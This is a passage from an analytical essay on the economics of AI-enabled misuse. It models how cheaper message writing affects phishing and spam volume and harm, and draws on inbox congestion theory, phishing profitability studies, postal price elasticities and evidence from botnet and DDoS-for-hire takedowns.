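The comparison with generic email also overstates the effect of personalisation, because most people who got a generic email had no public information online. Among the 600 who had some, the click rate averaged about 6 percent, ranging from 3.3 to 7.6 percent across subgroups. Compared with these recipients, AI personalisation raised the click rate by around 4.5 percentage points rather than 6 points.

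For a sender who will write to each target once, personalising is worthwhile only if the extra clicks are worth more than the extra writing costs. The software adds three cents per email and gains 4.5 clicks per 100 emails, or about 67 cents per additional click. Writing by hand costs roughly $3 more per email than using the software and gains about 14 more clicks per 100, or about $22 per additional click. So a sender does best with a generic email if a click is worth less than 67 cents, the software if it is worth between 67 cents and $22, and a person if it is worth more. At the scam worker's wage of about $2 an hour, the upper figure falls to around $1.50, assuming that such a worker could match a senior security researcher's emails. AI personalisation would then be the best choice only for clicks worth between 67 cents and about $1.50.

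A click in the experiment only opened a page explaining that the email was part of a training exercise, and nobody had to type in a password. To make money from a click, a real phisher still needs the password, a way past any second login check, an account with money in it and a transfer that the bank can't reverse. Herley counts an attack as a failure if it steals a banking password but can't move the money.

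Storm lost most of its targets after they clicked. Only one in 376 visitors to the pharmacy site tried to buy something. In two other Storm campaigns, which disguised malicious software as a program for viewing electronic postcards, one visitor in 12 ran the program. The average visit to the pharmacy site brought in 26 cents in sales. If a click on an AI-personalised email were worth the same, the email would bring in 2.6 cents and cost 3 cents to write. Personalisation would then lose money, despite more than doubling the headline click rate. But a click that led to a company's payment system could repay the cost thousands of times over.

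The rule is harder to apply when p differs between targets, because the sender should rank people by p × v instead of v alone. People with the longest online profiles clicked on AI-personalised emails about half as often as the others. If they are also the more senior staff, the most valuable targets may be the hardest to fool. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles and drifted away from the details that make an email feel personal. Better models might fix that, which would raise p for people near the top of the list.

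An attacker may need only one victim to break into an organisation. If recipients decide independently, fifty AI-personalised emails with a 10 percent click rate have a 99.5 percent chance of getting at least one click, and fifty generic emails with a 6 percent rate have a 95 percent chance. Once inside, the attacker gains little from further clicks there, however cheap the emails are, so any rise in volume would have to come mostly from attacks on other organisations.

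## What limited attention does to volume and to harm

The break-even rule left out congestion, which is economists' term for more messages arriving than the recipient will examine. A person with 200 messages and time for 50, for example, leaves most of them unopened. Paper mail was also congested. *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2003) reports that 46 percent of the bulk mail delivered in the United States went unopened to the landfill or the recycler. Its model shows how strongly congestion limits the volume of messages.

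### The last sender in a crowded inbox

The model has one recipient and many possible senders, each of whom can send her one message. The senders are ranked from most to least by what they would earn if she examined their message. The previous section instead ranked targets for one sender, but a curve of the same shape can describe both rankings. V is the number of messages sent, A is the number she examines, C is the cost of sending one, and π(n) is the nth sender's average earnings from a message she examines.

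She can't tell the messages apart until she opens them, so she picks at random, and each has a chance of A/V. The nth sender therefore expects to earn (A/V) × π(n). Senders join from the top of the list down until the last one only just breaks even:

(A/V) × π(V) = C

If sending is so expensive that the recipient has time for every message, the condition simplifies to π(V) = C, the rule from the previous section. Congestion begins only when C falls below a certain level.

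Now suppose, as before, that earnings fall by η percent for each one percent further down the list, so π(n) = K × n^(−η), where K is a constant. Putting this into the break-even condition and solving for V gives

V = (A × K / C)^(1/(1+η))

so that

ε = 1/(1+η)

compared with 1/η when there is no congestion. Since η can't be negative, ε can't be more than 1.

The limit of 1 doesn't depend on the particular curve. Multiplying both sides of the break-even condition by V gives V × C = A × π(V). The left side is the senders' total spending. On the right, A is fixed and π(V) never rises as V grows. Cheaper messages therefore can't increase total spending, as they would if the elasticity were above 1.

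In the earlier example, the elasticity was 1.2 and η was about 0.83. With congestion, the same η gives an elasticity of about 0.55, so a tenfold fall in cost multiplies volume by about 3.5 instead of 16. Summing (A/V) × π(n) over all senders gives total takings of V × C / (1 − η). V is 3.5 times as large and C a tenth as large, so takings fall to about 35 percent of what they were. The recipient still opens the same number of messages, but the average opened message now comes from a sender who earns less from it. These results assume that every sender is a misuser and that A stays fixed.

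The result is less reassuring if senders can repeat messages. Anderson and de Palma limit each sender to one message, which they justify for senders who are fairly alike. If the recipient examines half her mail, the best sender gains from sending a second copy once that sender earns more than twice as much per reading as the last sender. Suppose that in a badly overloaded inbox every sender already sends many copies, and sending then becomes ten times cheaper. If they all send ten times as many copies, each copy is a tenth as likely to get her attention. Everyone spends and earns the same as before, so nobody has a reason to act differently. The elasticity is then 1, and total takings don't fall. For this value of η, the elasticity therefore ranges from 0.55 to 1.

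### When the recipient opens less

Anderson and de Palma let the recipient choose A. She opens messages until the effort of opening another outweighs the benefit she expects from it. She can't see what a message contains before opening it, so she expects the average benefit. Cheaper sending brings in senders from further down the list. If their messages are also worth less to her, the average drops and she opens fewer.

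This lowers the elasticity further. If the recipient examines α percent less for each one percent rise in the mail she gets, the same algebra gives ε = 1/(1 + η + α). With α at 0.5, the tenfold fall in cost raises volume 2.7 times, and takings drop to 27 percent of their earlier level. Some people give up on an address. Anderson and de Palma cite an estimate that spam causes 16 percent of email address changes.

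Their main policy result is that a small tax on sending messages to a congested inbox raises the combined gains of the senders and the tax collector. The tax also helps the recipient if it removes the messages worth least to her. Cheap AI generation acts like a subsidy on sending, so it has the opposite effects.

They assume that examining a message can't leave the recipient worse off than ignoring it, because she can always throw it away. This suits advertising better than fraud, since a successful scam does leave her worse off. If she took that into account, she would open even fewer messages, but people probably judge their mail by the junk they notice, and they don't notice a successful scam in time.

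Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, studies the same overload with attention fixed, which corresponds to α = 0. The main choice in his model is whom to write to, because a given recipient is worth a lot to some senders and little to others. When messages are cheap, senders also write to people who probably won't be interested, and these messages crowd out ones from other senders that would have interested the recipients. A tax on messages stops the least promising ones. Van Zandt shows that when messages are cheap, every sender can gain from the tax if either the revenue goes back to senders in lump sums or senders know enough about their recipients.

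He describes this as moving the work of screening from recipients to senders, who know what is in their messages. The argument is weaker when applied to fraud, because a fraudster knows his message is fraudulent but a price on sending only makes him consider whether it is profitable. Anderson and de Palma describe a version of this problem that they name after Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good. Suppose a scam earns its sender $50 per reading and a shop's newsletter earns $5. All messages have the same chance of being opened, so if there are enough scammers, they keep joining until a scam's expected earnings only cover the cost of sending it. At that point the shop loses money on every newsletter and stops sending them.

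### Free entry and the harvest curve

Misusers can use up the money they are after as well as people's attention. In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) apply the economics of fishing grounds to phishing. They treat the money that phishers could get at as a pool that refills over time. Each theft drains the pool and makes the victim guard their remaining money more carefully. Nothing is stolen if nobody phishes, and nothing is left to steal if everybody gets phished every day, so the amount that phishers can go on stealing year after year, which fisheries economists call the sustainable harvest, must peak somewhere in between.

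No phisher can stop others from drawing on the pool, so phishing has free entry, and newcomers arrive until it pays no better than their alternatives. At that point total revenue equals total cost, and the average phisher earns only enough to cover the cost of the effort, including the wages given up elsewhere.

When someone automates part of the work, the first users of the new tool make a profit. This attracts others, and effort grows until average earnings fall to the new, lower cost. If effort was already past the peak of the harvest curve, the extra phishing reduces the total stolen.

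In the simplest curve of this kind, the harvest is proportional to e × (1 − e), where e is effort as a share of the level that would empty the pool. The harvest peaks at e = 1/2. Average earnings per unit of effort are proportional to 1 − e, so if each unit costs a fraction c of what the first unit would earn, newcomers stop arriving when e = 1 − c.

| Cost of effort (c) | Effort (e) | Money stolen (e × (1 − e)) |
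|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

When the cost halves from 0.8 to 0.4, effort triples and theft rises by half. Halving the cost again, to 0.2, raises effort by a third but reduces theft by a third.

If attempts measure effort, the total stolen under free entry equals total spending, V × C, which shrinks as attempts get cheaper only if ε is below 1. Being past the peak is therefore equivalent to having an elasticity below 1, so a good estimate of the elasticity would determine whether the peak has passed.

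Herley and Florêncio think phishing must be past the peak. They argue that before the peak, more effort still raises total revenue, so newcomers would keep coming. They allow exceptions where costs exceed revenue at the peak or where barriers keep newcomers out. The first exception covers much more than they suggest, because a newcomer cares about average earnings, which fall from the first phisher onward. In the top row of the table, effort settles at 0.2, well short of the peak, and phishing is still viable. We therefore can't tell from theory alone which side of the peak phishing is on.

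Herley and Florêncio's data don't settle the question either. They cite a survey in which 66 percent of people had received a phishing email, and conclude that few profitable targets can be left. They also estimate how much phishers steal. About 0.37 percent of 165 million US web users typed a password into a phishing site each year. If half of these had an account compromised and lost $200, the median loss, the total was $61 million a year, a fiftieth of a widely quoted survey estimate. They warn that their figure could be off by a factor of two or more. The $61 million comes to about $540 for each of the 113,000 participants that other researchers had counted in an underground market.

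Such low pay is good evidence of free entry. Herley said in Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* that "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs." But free entry drives average pay down on both sides of the peak, so low pay doesn't show which side phishing is on. By the paper's own figures, only about one web user in 540 lost money to phishing in a year, so the pool of victims doesn't look exhausted, unless most people would never fall for it.

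A better test is whether total losses rise or fall as attempts get cheaper. Reported losses don't suggest that the business is shrinking. Hook Security's *Security Awareness Training Statistics 2026* (2026) quotes an FBI total of $20.9 billion for cybercrime in 2025. But that figure covers far more than phishing, and the pool of money available to steal has grown since 2008 as people have moved more of it online. That growth could make losses rise even if cheaper attempts, on their own, reduced them.

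The model probably fits bulk phishing with bought kits better than it fits the scam compounds. A compound needs guards, launderers and skilled closers, so newcomers can't easily enter, and existing operators can earn more than they could elsewhere for years. With entry restricted, effort can stay below the peak, and in that range cheaper attempts mean more stolen money.

Newcomers may also misjudge their chances. Herley and Florêncio compare phishing to the Klondike gold rush, in which more than 100,000 people set out within six months of the first news reaching Seattle, and the gold was largely gone within two years. Stories of easy money keep attracting beginners, and experienced phishers may do better selling them tools than phishing. Phishers as a group could then lose money, and volume would be higher than the break-even rule predicts. Each message adds to the damage to people's trust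 in email, and Herley and Florêncio think this damage matters more than the stolen dollars, so they find little consolation in a fall in theft.

### Scams among honest mail

In the first example, congestion protects the recipient because she can open at most 50 scams a day and scams compete only with other scams. But real inboxes also contain honest mail, and extra scams can take attention from it rather than from other scams.

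Let S be the number of scams, L the number of honest messages and A the number of messages she reads, picked at random. Her exposure to scams is

A × S / (S + L)

If the number of scams (S) rises by one percent and the number of legitimate messages (L) stays the same, along with everything else, exposure rises by L/(S + L) percent, the legitimate share of the inbox. If 80 percent of the inbox is legitimate, one percent more scams means 0.8 percent more exposure. Saturation offers the recipient little protection unless scams already make up most of the inbox.

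Suppose a user receives 100 messages a day, 20 of them scams, and reads 50 at random. On average, she sees 10 scams and 40 honest messages. If the number of scams triples to 60, she receives 140 messages and sees about 21 scams and 29 honest messages. Her exposure to scams has more than doubled, and she also misses 11 more honest messages than before, which a count of fraud victims would leave out.

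Honest mail also weakens the brake on the scammers themselves. When scams are a small part of the inbox, sending more of them hardly changes the chance that she opens any given one. If σ is the share of scams in the inbox and honest senders don't react, the break-even condition gives

ε = 1/(η + σ)

This equals 1/η when scams are very rare and 1/(1+η) when the inbox contains only scams. The table shows the effect of a 1% fall in the cost per attempt when η = 0.83.

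| Scams as a share of the inbox | Change in scams sent | Change in scams read | Change in scammers' takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | +1.2% | +1.2% | +0.2% |
| 20% | +0.97% | +0.77% | −0.03% |
| 50% | +0.75% | +0.38% | −0.25% |
| 100% | +0.55% | 0 | −0.45% |

In the middle rows, she reads more scams but scammers take less money, because the newcomers run the scams that earn least per reading. The gap widens with larger changes. Starting from 20 scams and 80 honest messages, a tenfold fall in cost raises the number of scams to about 130. She reads 31 scams a day instead of 10, and only 19 honest messages instead of 40. Scammers take about a third less money from her inbox. If each scam she reads is as likely to fool her as before, successful frauds triple even though the total loss shrinks.

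The calculation assumes that honest senders keep sending as many messages as before. If some of them stop, as the shop did, she would see even more scams. With 60 scams and 50 honest messages, she would see 27 of the scams.

People choose which mail to open. Anderson and de Palma consider a recipient who sorts her mail by the envelope or subject line before opening it. She throws some away, sets aside bills and letters from home that she will certainly read, and opens the doubtful remainder only if she has time. A crude scam lands in the doubtful pile and competes with other junk, so saturation limits it quite well. A message that appears to come from her bank or manager joins the mail she always reads, where there is no congestion. Senders personalise emails to get them into the pile she always reads, and language models have made such emails cheap to produce.

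### How people behave when they get more mail

The largest study of overloaded inboxes, *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015), analysed 16 billion emails sent or received by two million Yahoo Mail users who had agreed to take part. Users replied to about 25 percent of their mail on days when they received little, and to less than 5 percent on days with around 100 messages. The total number of replies still rose. If a quiet day means ten messages, a user sends an average of 2.5 replies that day and at most five on a day with ten times as much mail.

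Much of the extra mail was presumably advertising that nobody would answer, but Kooti and colleagues found the same decline in reply rates when they counted only messages from people the user had written to. Teenagers kept replying to a constant share of their mail as it increased, while the decline was steeper in each older age group.

These figures support the idea of limited attention, but they can't be used to estimate A. People read many emails without replying, and a phishing link needs only a click. The study also compares busy days with quiet ones rather than testing the effect of adding mail. Users replied faster and wrote less on busy days, so someone in a hurry may open fewer scams but look less carefully at each one.

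Experiments disagree on whether a heavy mental workload makes people more vulnerable to phishing. In a study described by Binghamton University, 977 people had to spot phishing messages while memorising other information, and their accuracy fell sharply when the memory task was hard. Russello and Lottridge (2024) gave 26 people half an hour to deal with 45 emails, four of them phishing. Those with a high workload spent half as much time reading, but the study found no overall effect of workload on how many people fell for the phishing. With so few people and only four phishing emails each, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

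People may get better at spotting scams when they receive more of them. People looking for something rare, such as a weapon in a luggage scan, tend to miss it more often. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested this with 300 simulated work emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1 percent. If that holds generally, a rise in volume makes recipients more alert and each scam less likely to succeed. In the inbox with 60 scams, the success probability would have to drop by more than half to cancel the rise in exposure.

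But the evidence for this is thin. Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019) points out that the sample was 33 students. At the 1 percent phishing rate, each student saw only three attacks. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the result with more emails, and real ones, at phishing rates of 1, 3, 5 and 20 percent, and found no significant difference. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, conclude from several experiments that heavy email load and infrequent phishing can both affect people's judgements. But their participants were close to guessing throughout, and overconfident, so vigilance could do little to help.

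Results from training studies are consistent with Sawyer and Hancock's. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, found that people who saw phishing more often during training became better at telling it apart from legitimate email. But they also got feedback on their answers, which people rarely get in real inboxes. On this evidence, I would include a vigilance effect in a volume estimate only as one end of a range.

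### Half the uploads, few of the streams

In music streaming, volume has grown sharply while attention has barely changed. The French service Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in early 2025 and 75,000 in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *The flood of AI music is reshaping how streaming platforms handle new uploads*. By June it received nearly 90,000 a day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*. AI tracks now make up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1 to 3 percent of streams, according to Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, a company announcement from October.

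Saturation probably explains part of this gap, since listeners have only so many hours and spend them on music they know. But Deezer also detects AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and playlists, which are how many listeners find new music. New uploads also compete with everything recorded before them, so even an ordinary batch of new tracks would get a much smaller share of streams than of uploads.

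Listeners don't seem to be filtering out AI songs by ear. In a survey Deezer commissioned, 97 percent of people failed to tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test. Without the detection tool, AI songs' share of streams might be much higher.

Deezer found that up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had faked plays to collect royalties. If that rate still applies, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams. Listeners' limited attention doesn't protect against this kind of misuse, because the fraudster fakes the listening too. Deezer limits it instead by excluding the fake streams it detects from royalty payments. In July it also announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had streamed for six months.

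### Filters and assistants that read the mail

Most messages now pass through software that can change what reaches readers and how much of it gets attention. The software's effect on the elasticity can be counterintuitive.

A filter that removes the same share of every kind of mail doesn't reduce the recipient's exposure as long as she still has more than she can read. In Anderson and de Palma's sorting model, a filter that lets through half of all messages makes each one half as likely to arrive but twice as likely to be opened if it does.

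A filter that catches mainly scams is much more useful, but it also takes away the protection of saturation, so the number of scams a recipient sees depends more on how many are sent. Suppose a filter stops 95 percent of scams and no honest mail. With 20 scams and 80 honest messages sent a day, the recipient still reads 50 messages but sees only 0.6 scams instead of 10. If scammers triple their output to 60, she sees 1.8, almost three times as many. Her inbox is now nearly all honest, so by the honest-share rule her exposure rises almost in proportion to volume.

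An AI assistant that summarises mail raises A by making each message quicker to deal with, and senders respond by sending more. In the formula for a congested inbox, V depends on A/C, so doubling the number of messages a recipient gets through increases volume as much as halving the cost of sending. At η = 0.83, either change increases volume by 46 percent.

If the assistant reads everything, congestion ends. A equals V, the break-even condition goes back to π(V) = C, and the elasticity returns from 0.55 to 1.2. The number of scams the reader sees then depends on the share the assistant passes on. In the inbox with 60 scams and 80 honest messages, an unaided reader sees 21 scams. If the assistant passes on one scam in ten and condenses the remaining mail so that she can read all of it, she sees six. But her limited attention no longer caps the number of scams she sees. If cheaper attempts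 brought 600 scams a day, she would see 60 with the assistant, compared with about 44 without it before she ran out of time.

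## What earlier changes in cost did to spam, calls and attacks

The models so far allow an elasticity anywhere from about 0.5 to well above 1, and past changes in cost might narrow that range. A useful case would be one where the price of sending changed, senders could still send, and both price and volume were recorded. Advertising by post comes closest because it is legal and metered. The best-known criminal cases are harder to use because police or network companies took away the senders' equipment, which affected their ability to send as well as their costs.

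### Advertising mail

For more than 30 years, the US Postal Service has used statistical models to separate the effect of postage on mail volume from the effects of the economy, population, competing media, the season and events such as elections. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Analysis of Postal Price Elasticities* (2013) lists 133 elasticity estimates from these models, covering letters, advertising mail and periodicals. Only nine are above 1, and none of those is from 2011 or 2012, the latest years listed. A consulting firm hired by the Inspector General's office found faults in the models, but correcting them barely changed the estimates.

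Advertising mail responds to price more than other mail. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Projecting Mail Volume* (2025) assumes an elasticity of 0.6 to 1.0 for it, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 for letters and bills. These numbers are inputs to a forecast rather than new measurements. The Postal Service questioned the 1.0 figure, because at that elasticity raising prices brings in no extra revenue. The Inspector General's office replied that it wanted to test a scenario in which advertisers became more sensitive to price.

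The break-even rule may explain why advertisers respond more to postage increases than people paying bills do. When the economy is weak, businesses cut back on "prospecting" mail, which goes to people who have never bought from them. These recipients are closest to the break-even point, so a rise in postage should remove them from mailing lists first.

The postal figures measure how mail volume responds to postage, but advertisers also pay for printing, design and address lists. If postage is half the total cost, then by the cost-share formula an elasticity of 0.8 with respect to postage means an ε of 1.6 with respect to total cost. So ε for advertising mail could be above 1 even though nearly all the published figures are below 1.

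Neither number is safe to apply to a very large fall in cost, since postage has never fallen a hundredfold. Comparing spam with advertising mail gives a crude check. In the 2000s, a spam email cost about 1/3,000 as much to send as an advertising letter. Reiley and Rao estimated spam at about 100 billion emails a day, or some 36 trillion a year, while Americans received about 80 billion pieces of advertising mail in 2012. If a single elasticity accounted for this roughly 460-fold difference, it would be just under 0.8. With an elasticity of 1.6, there would have been more than 300,000 times as many spam emails as pieces of advertising mail.

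This comparison is loose, because it sets worldwide spam against one country's post, and most firms that mail catalogues would never send spam at any price. But it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that an elasticity above 1 holds when the cost falls several thousandfold.

The postal data also show that a simple before-and-after comparison can be badly misleading. Over the past decade, the volume of US advertising mail fell by 28 percent and revenue from it by 13 percent, so revenue per piece rose by about 21 percent before inflation. Dividing the logarithmic change in volume by the logarithmic change in revenue per piece gives an elasticity of 1.7. That is far above the 0.6 to 1.0 in the auditor's forecast, because the calculation attributes the whole decline to postage, including the advertising that moved online. Criminal markets change at least as fast, and researchers have much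 less data to correct for those changes.

### Postage on email and cheaper CAPTCHAs

An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher sets the price. *Pricing Electronic Mail to Solve the Problem of Spam* (Kraut, Sunder and colleagues, 2005) reports two laboratory experiments on charging for email. When senders had to pay postage, they sent fewer messages and chose more carefully what to send. Intel funded the experiments, according to Yale Daily News.

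This shows the direction of the response, but a count of messages isn't enough to calculate an elasticity. A percentage increase from zero postage is undefined, so the calculation would also need a value for the senders' time and effort, which are the rest of the cost. The laboratory participants also weren't spammers, who would compare the postage with what a message earns.

Kraut and colleagues also found that recipients didn't treat the postage as a sign that a message was important. A charge on email might therefore reduce the amount of email without helping recipients choose which messages to open.

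Spammers hire people to solve the CAPTCHAs that guard free email accounts. According to Reiley and Rao, the advertised price of this work fell from nearly $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs to $1 between 2007 and 2009, as the work moved from Eastern Europe to India, China and Southeast Asia.

How much this lowered the cost of an email depends on how many emails an account sent before Yahoo closed it. If it sent 100, the cost of the CAPTCHA fell from $100 to $10 per million emails, a saving larger than the $80 that spam delivery used to cost. If it sent 10,000, the cost fell from $1 to 10 cents per million, a negligible saving.

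In 2011, Yahoo received about 2.5 million sign-ups a day and closed roughly half of the new accounts within a week. Solving the CAPTCHAs for the closed accounts would have cost about $1,250 a day at $1 per thousand, compared with $12,500 at the old rate of $10 per thousand. Estimating an elasticity would also require the number of fake sign-ups in 2007, before the price fell, and an adjustment for the growth of free email between 2007 and 2011.

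### Calls and text messages

Phone calls and texts have also changed in price, though each change came with complications. India has both limited and charged for bulk text messages. The charge is close to a pure price rise, since senders keep their equipment and can continue if texting is still profitable. The limit adds nothing to the cost of a text until the sender reaches it, after which the next text costs as much as getting another SIM card.

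Internet telephony made automated calls much cheaper in the United States, but it also made it easier to fake the number on the recipient's screen. People are more likely to answer a familiar-looking number, so p rose while C fell. Both changes increase volume under the break-even rule, so attributing all the growth in robocalls to cheaper calling would overestimate ε.

Phone companies have since introduced caller authentication, which checks whether a caller is entitled to use the number shown. This should mainly lower p, because a faked number becomes less convincing, while the charge for making a call can stay the same. Callers can respond by renting genuine numbers, which raises C. A fall in robocalls after authentication would therefore be a response to the ratio p/C, and researchers could infer little about the effect of price alone unless they also measured how often people answered.

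### McColo and the botnets

On 11 November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm, from the internet after the Washington Post showed them evidence of what its customers were doing. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) says this cut off the controllers of six major botnets. The botnets controlled from McColo had sent more than 75 percent of the world's spam, according to *Spam levels recover* (Virus Bulletin, 2009).

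Google (2009) saw spam fall by 70 percent. The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus saw attempts to deliver it fall by about 60 percent, but other reports ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus thinks the low figures probably came from places that counted spam only after their blocklists had rejected much of it.

Clayton's records from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers fit this explanation. For customers whose mail the provider checked for nonexistent addresses, the number of emails rejected by that check fell from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000. Rejections of mail from blacklisted computers also fell by more than spam as a whole. The botnets had been sending a lot of the spam that is easiest to block, so recipients may have noticed a smaller change than the fall in the totals.

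Spam took months to return to normal, although someone quoted in Schneier on Security's *Most Spam Came from a Single Web Hosting Firm* expected it to take about a week. Volume began rising again after two weeks, and by January 2009 Google found it 156 percent above the November low, or about 77 percent of its old level. Google dated the full recovery to the second half of March, while eWeek reports that the security firm MessageLabs dated it to February.

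The first weeks after McColo was disconnected can't provide an elasticity, because the infected computers had simply lost their instructions and spammers weren't responding to a large rise in cost. Spamhaus reports that when another network reconnected McColo for a few hours, the bots it controlled started sending spam again. Their operators evidently still found spam worth sending at the old cost, and had stopped only because they had lost control of the machines.

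The recovery is also hard to interpret, because it is unclear whether the cost per email returned to its old level after spammers rebuilt their systems. If it did, volume should return to its old level whatever the value of ε. If the new systems were permanently more expensive, a full recovery would suggest that ε is low. Google's security staff suspected that spammers had adopted new methods to survive another such shutdown. These methods presumably cost something, but perhaps very little when spread over billions of emails.

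*Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) adds that spam fell in 87 percent of the regions that sent it. But the number of sources identified as spammers kept rising, so infected computers were evidently not scarce for long.

A later takedown had a smaller immediate effect. In March 2011, Microsoft and several partners used court orders to seize the control servers of Rustock, a botnet of over a million computers that could send 30 billion emails a day. Reiley and Rao report that global spam fell by a third. This drop, too, reflects Rustock's share of spam-sending capacity rather than how spammers respond to a price.

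### Attacks for hire

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell such attacks to people with few technical skills, including teenagers who want to disrupt online exams or knock opponents out of a game. Subscriptions start at a few dollars, and about $20 buys a month of unlimited use. Since an unlimited subscriber pays nothing extra for one more attack, the price mostly affects how many people subscribe. This is the response of the number of actors, written earlier as ε_N.

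In December 2018, police in several countries seized the web addresses of fifteen large booters. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) found that, three days later, one of them had a new address among the world's million most popular sites. The operator had registered it in advance. The seizures also left in place the reflectors, which are misconfigured computers that booters use to amplify their attacks, so other booters could keep using them.

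Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when they seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. They seized another 13 addresses in May 2023. The UK's National Crime Agency also ran fake booters that warned anyone who registered. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) compares four sources of data on attacks, including decoy computers that record attempts to use them as reflectors. The table shows the weekly number of attacks before and after the first wave of seizures. The last column converts the coefficients of the paper's statistical model, which allows for trends and seasons, into percentages.

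| Source of data | Before | After | Fall after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoys) | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot (decoys) | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, attacks of the type booters favour | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Netscout, other attacks | 300,000 | 240,000 | 1%, not significant |
| Booters' own published counts | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

Even the adjusted falls may overstate the effect of the seizures, because attacks often decline around Christmas. For Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, the same model estimates a fall of 37 percent in the Hopscotch data and 18 percent in the Netscout data on the attacks that booters favour, about as large as the falls a year later. The other two sources show no significant drop in 2021, so the takedown probably had some effect, but Vu and colleagues treat the measured fall as an upper bound on it.

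Attacks returned to their previous level within about six weeks. Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of those within 19 hours, though their new addresses drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones. Small new booters took up some of the demand, and the two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves. After the second wave, all 11 seized booters returned, and the number of attacks did not clearly change.

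Here too, the change in cost is unknown, because Vu and colleagues did not track subscription prices before and after the seizures. Some operators gave customers free extra days to make up for the interruption, which if anything lowered the price. But customers also had to find a working booter, register again and worry more about arrest. If all this was equivalent to doubling the price of an attack, the adjusted falls of 13 to 43 percent imply an elasticity between 0.2 and 0.8. If it was equivalent to a tenfold increase, they imply 0.06 to 0.25. Part of the fall also came from booters being offline, which isn't a response to cost.

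### Raising the cost without removing the supplier

A cheaper police campaign provides a better test. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency spent only a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements warning people in the UK who searched for DDoS services that such attacks are illegal. According to earlier research that Vu and colleagues describe, attacks on UK targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

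The advertisements raised customers' perceived risk of punishment, which is part of the cost per attempt, but took no booter offline. The other countries show roughly what would have happened without the advertisements, so this is good evidence that the number of attacks responds to cost even when booters remain available. Calculating ε would require putting a money value on the added fear of arrest. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results, so the size of the effect may depend on how seriously people take the warning.

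In 2017, PayPal closed accounts connected to booters. The booters could still launch attacks, but customers had to find another way to pay, and revenue dropped significantly before the booters switched to cryptocurrency. Attacks may have fallen less than revenue, because customers who had already paid for a subscription could go on attacking.

### How long the response takes

When an attempt gets cheaper, existing misusers can at first send only as much as their equipment and staff allow. Over time they can expand and newcomers can join, so the long-run elasticity should be larger than the short-run one. The response to a rise in cost is also delayed, because misusers have already spent money on their equipment. A spammer may keep using an existing botnet but decide not to build another.

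The takedowns suggest how long misuse takes to adjust to a change in cost. Booter attacks took about six weeks to return to their old number, and spam took three to four months to recover after McColo. An analyst who counted messages a month after a fall in cost would probably miss much of the response, while a count after a year might capture most of it. But expanding could take longer than rebuilding, because a spammer who has lost a botnet still has customers and a way to collect money, while one who wants to triple in size needs more of both.

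The elasticity can also change because the mix of people changes. The USPS Office of Inspector General expected mailers to become more sensitive to price as email and online advertising spread, and was surprised to find no sign of this in 2013. It suggested that the customers most willing to leave had already left. Vu and colleagues similarly suggest that the first wave may have driven out the less committed booter operators, leaving a group on whom the second wave had little effect.

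A fall in cost, by contrast, attracts people whom the old price had kept out. They may respond to price differently from those who carried on after a price rise, so an elasticity measured among determined spammers or loyal mailers could be too low for misuse that AI has made cheaper.

### Which episodes apply to AI

Advertising mail is the best guide to bulk misuse for money. Advertisers, like scammers, send messages as long as the expected return covers the cost, and estimates of how they respond to price draw on decades of data. The main weakness of the comparison is that advertisers don't risk arrest or blocked accounts. If these risks grow with volume, a fraudster will respond less to cheaper messages than an advertiser would.

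The fall in CAPTCHA prices is the closest match to what AI does to costs. In both cases, the cost of a task that spammers had to pay people to do fell to about a tenth or less, while the other costs of sending did not change. Counts of fake accounts before and after the fall in CAPTCHA prices could provide an elasticity for this kind of change.

The McColo shutdown and the booter seizures are more relevant to what happens when an AI company closes a misuser's account, because that also removes a supplier. They can't show how much misuse grows when text gets cheaper. If an equally good model is available elsewhere, the misuser may switch as quickly as a booter operator can set up a new web address. A ban would have a longer effect if many misusers depended on one service that was hard to replace. The spammers who used McColo did, but even they were back within four months.

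## What happened to spam and fraud after AI made text cheap

Unlike these episodes, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made writing cheaper. If misuse responds strongly to cost, we would expect more spam and fraud since then.

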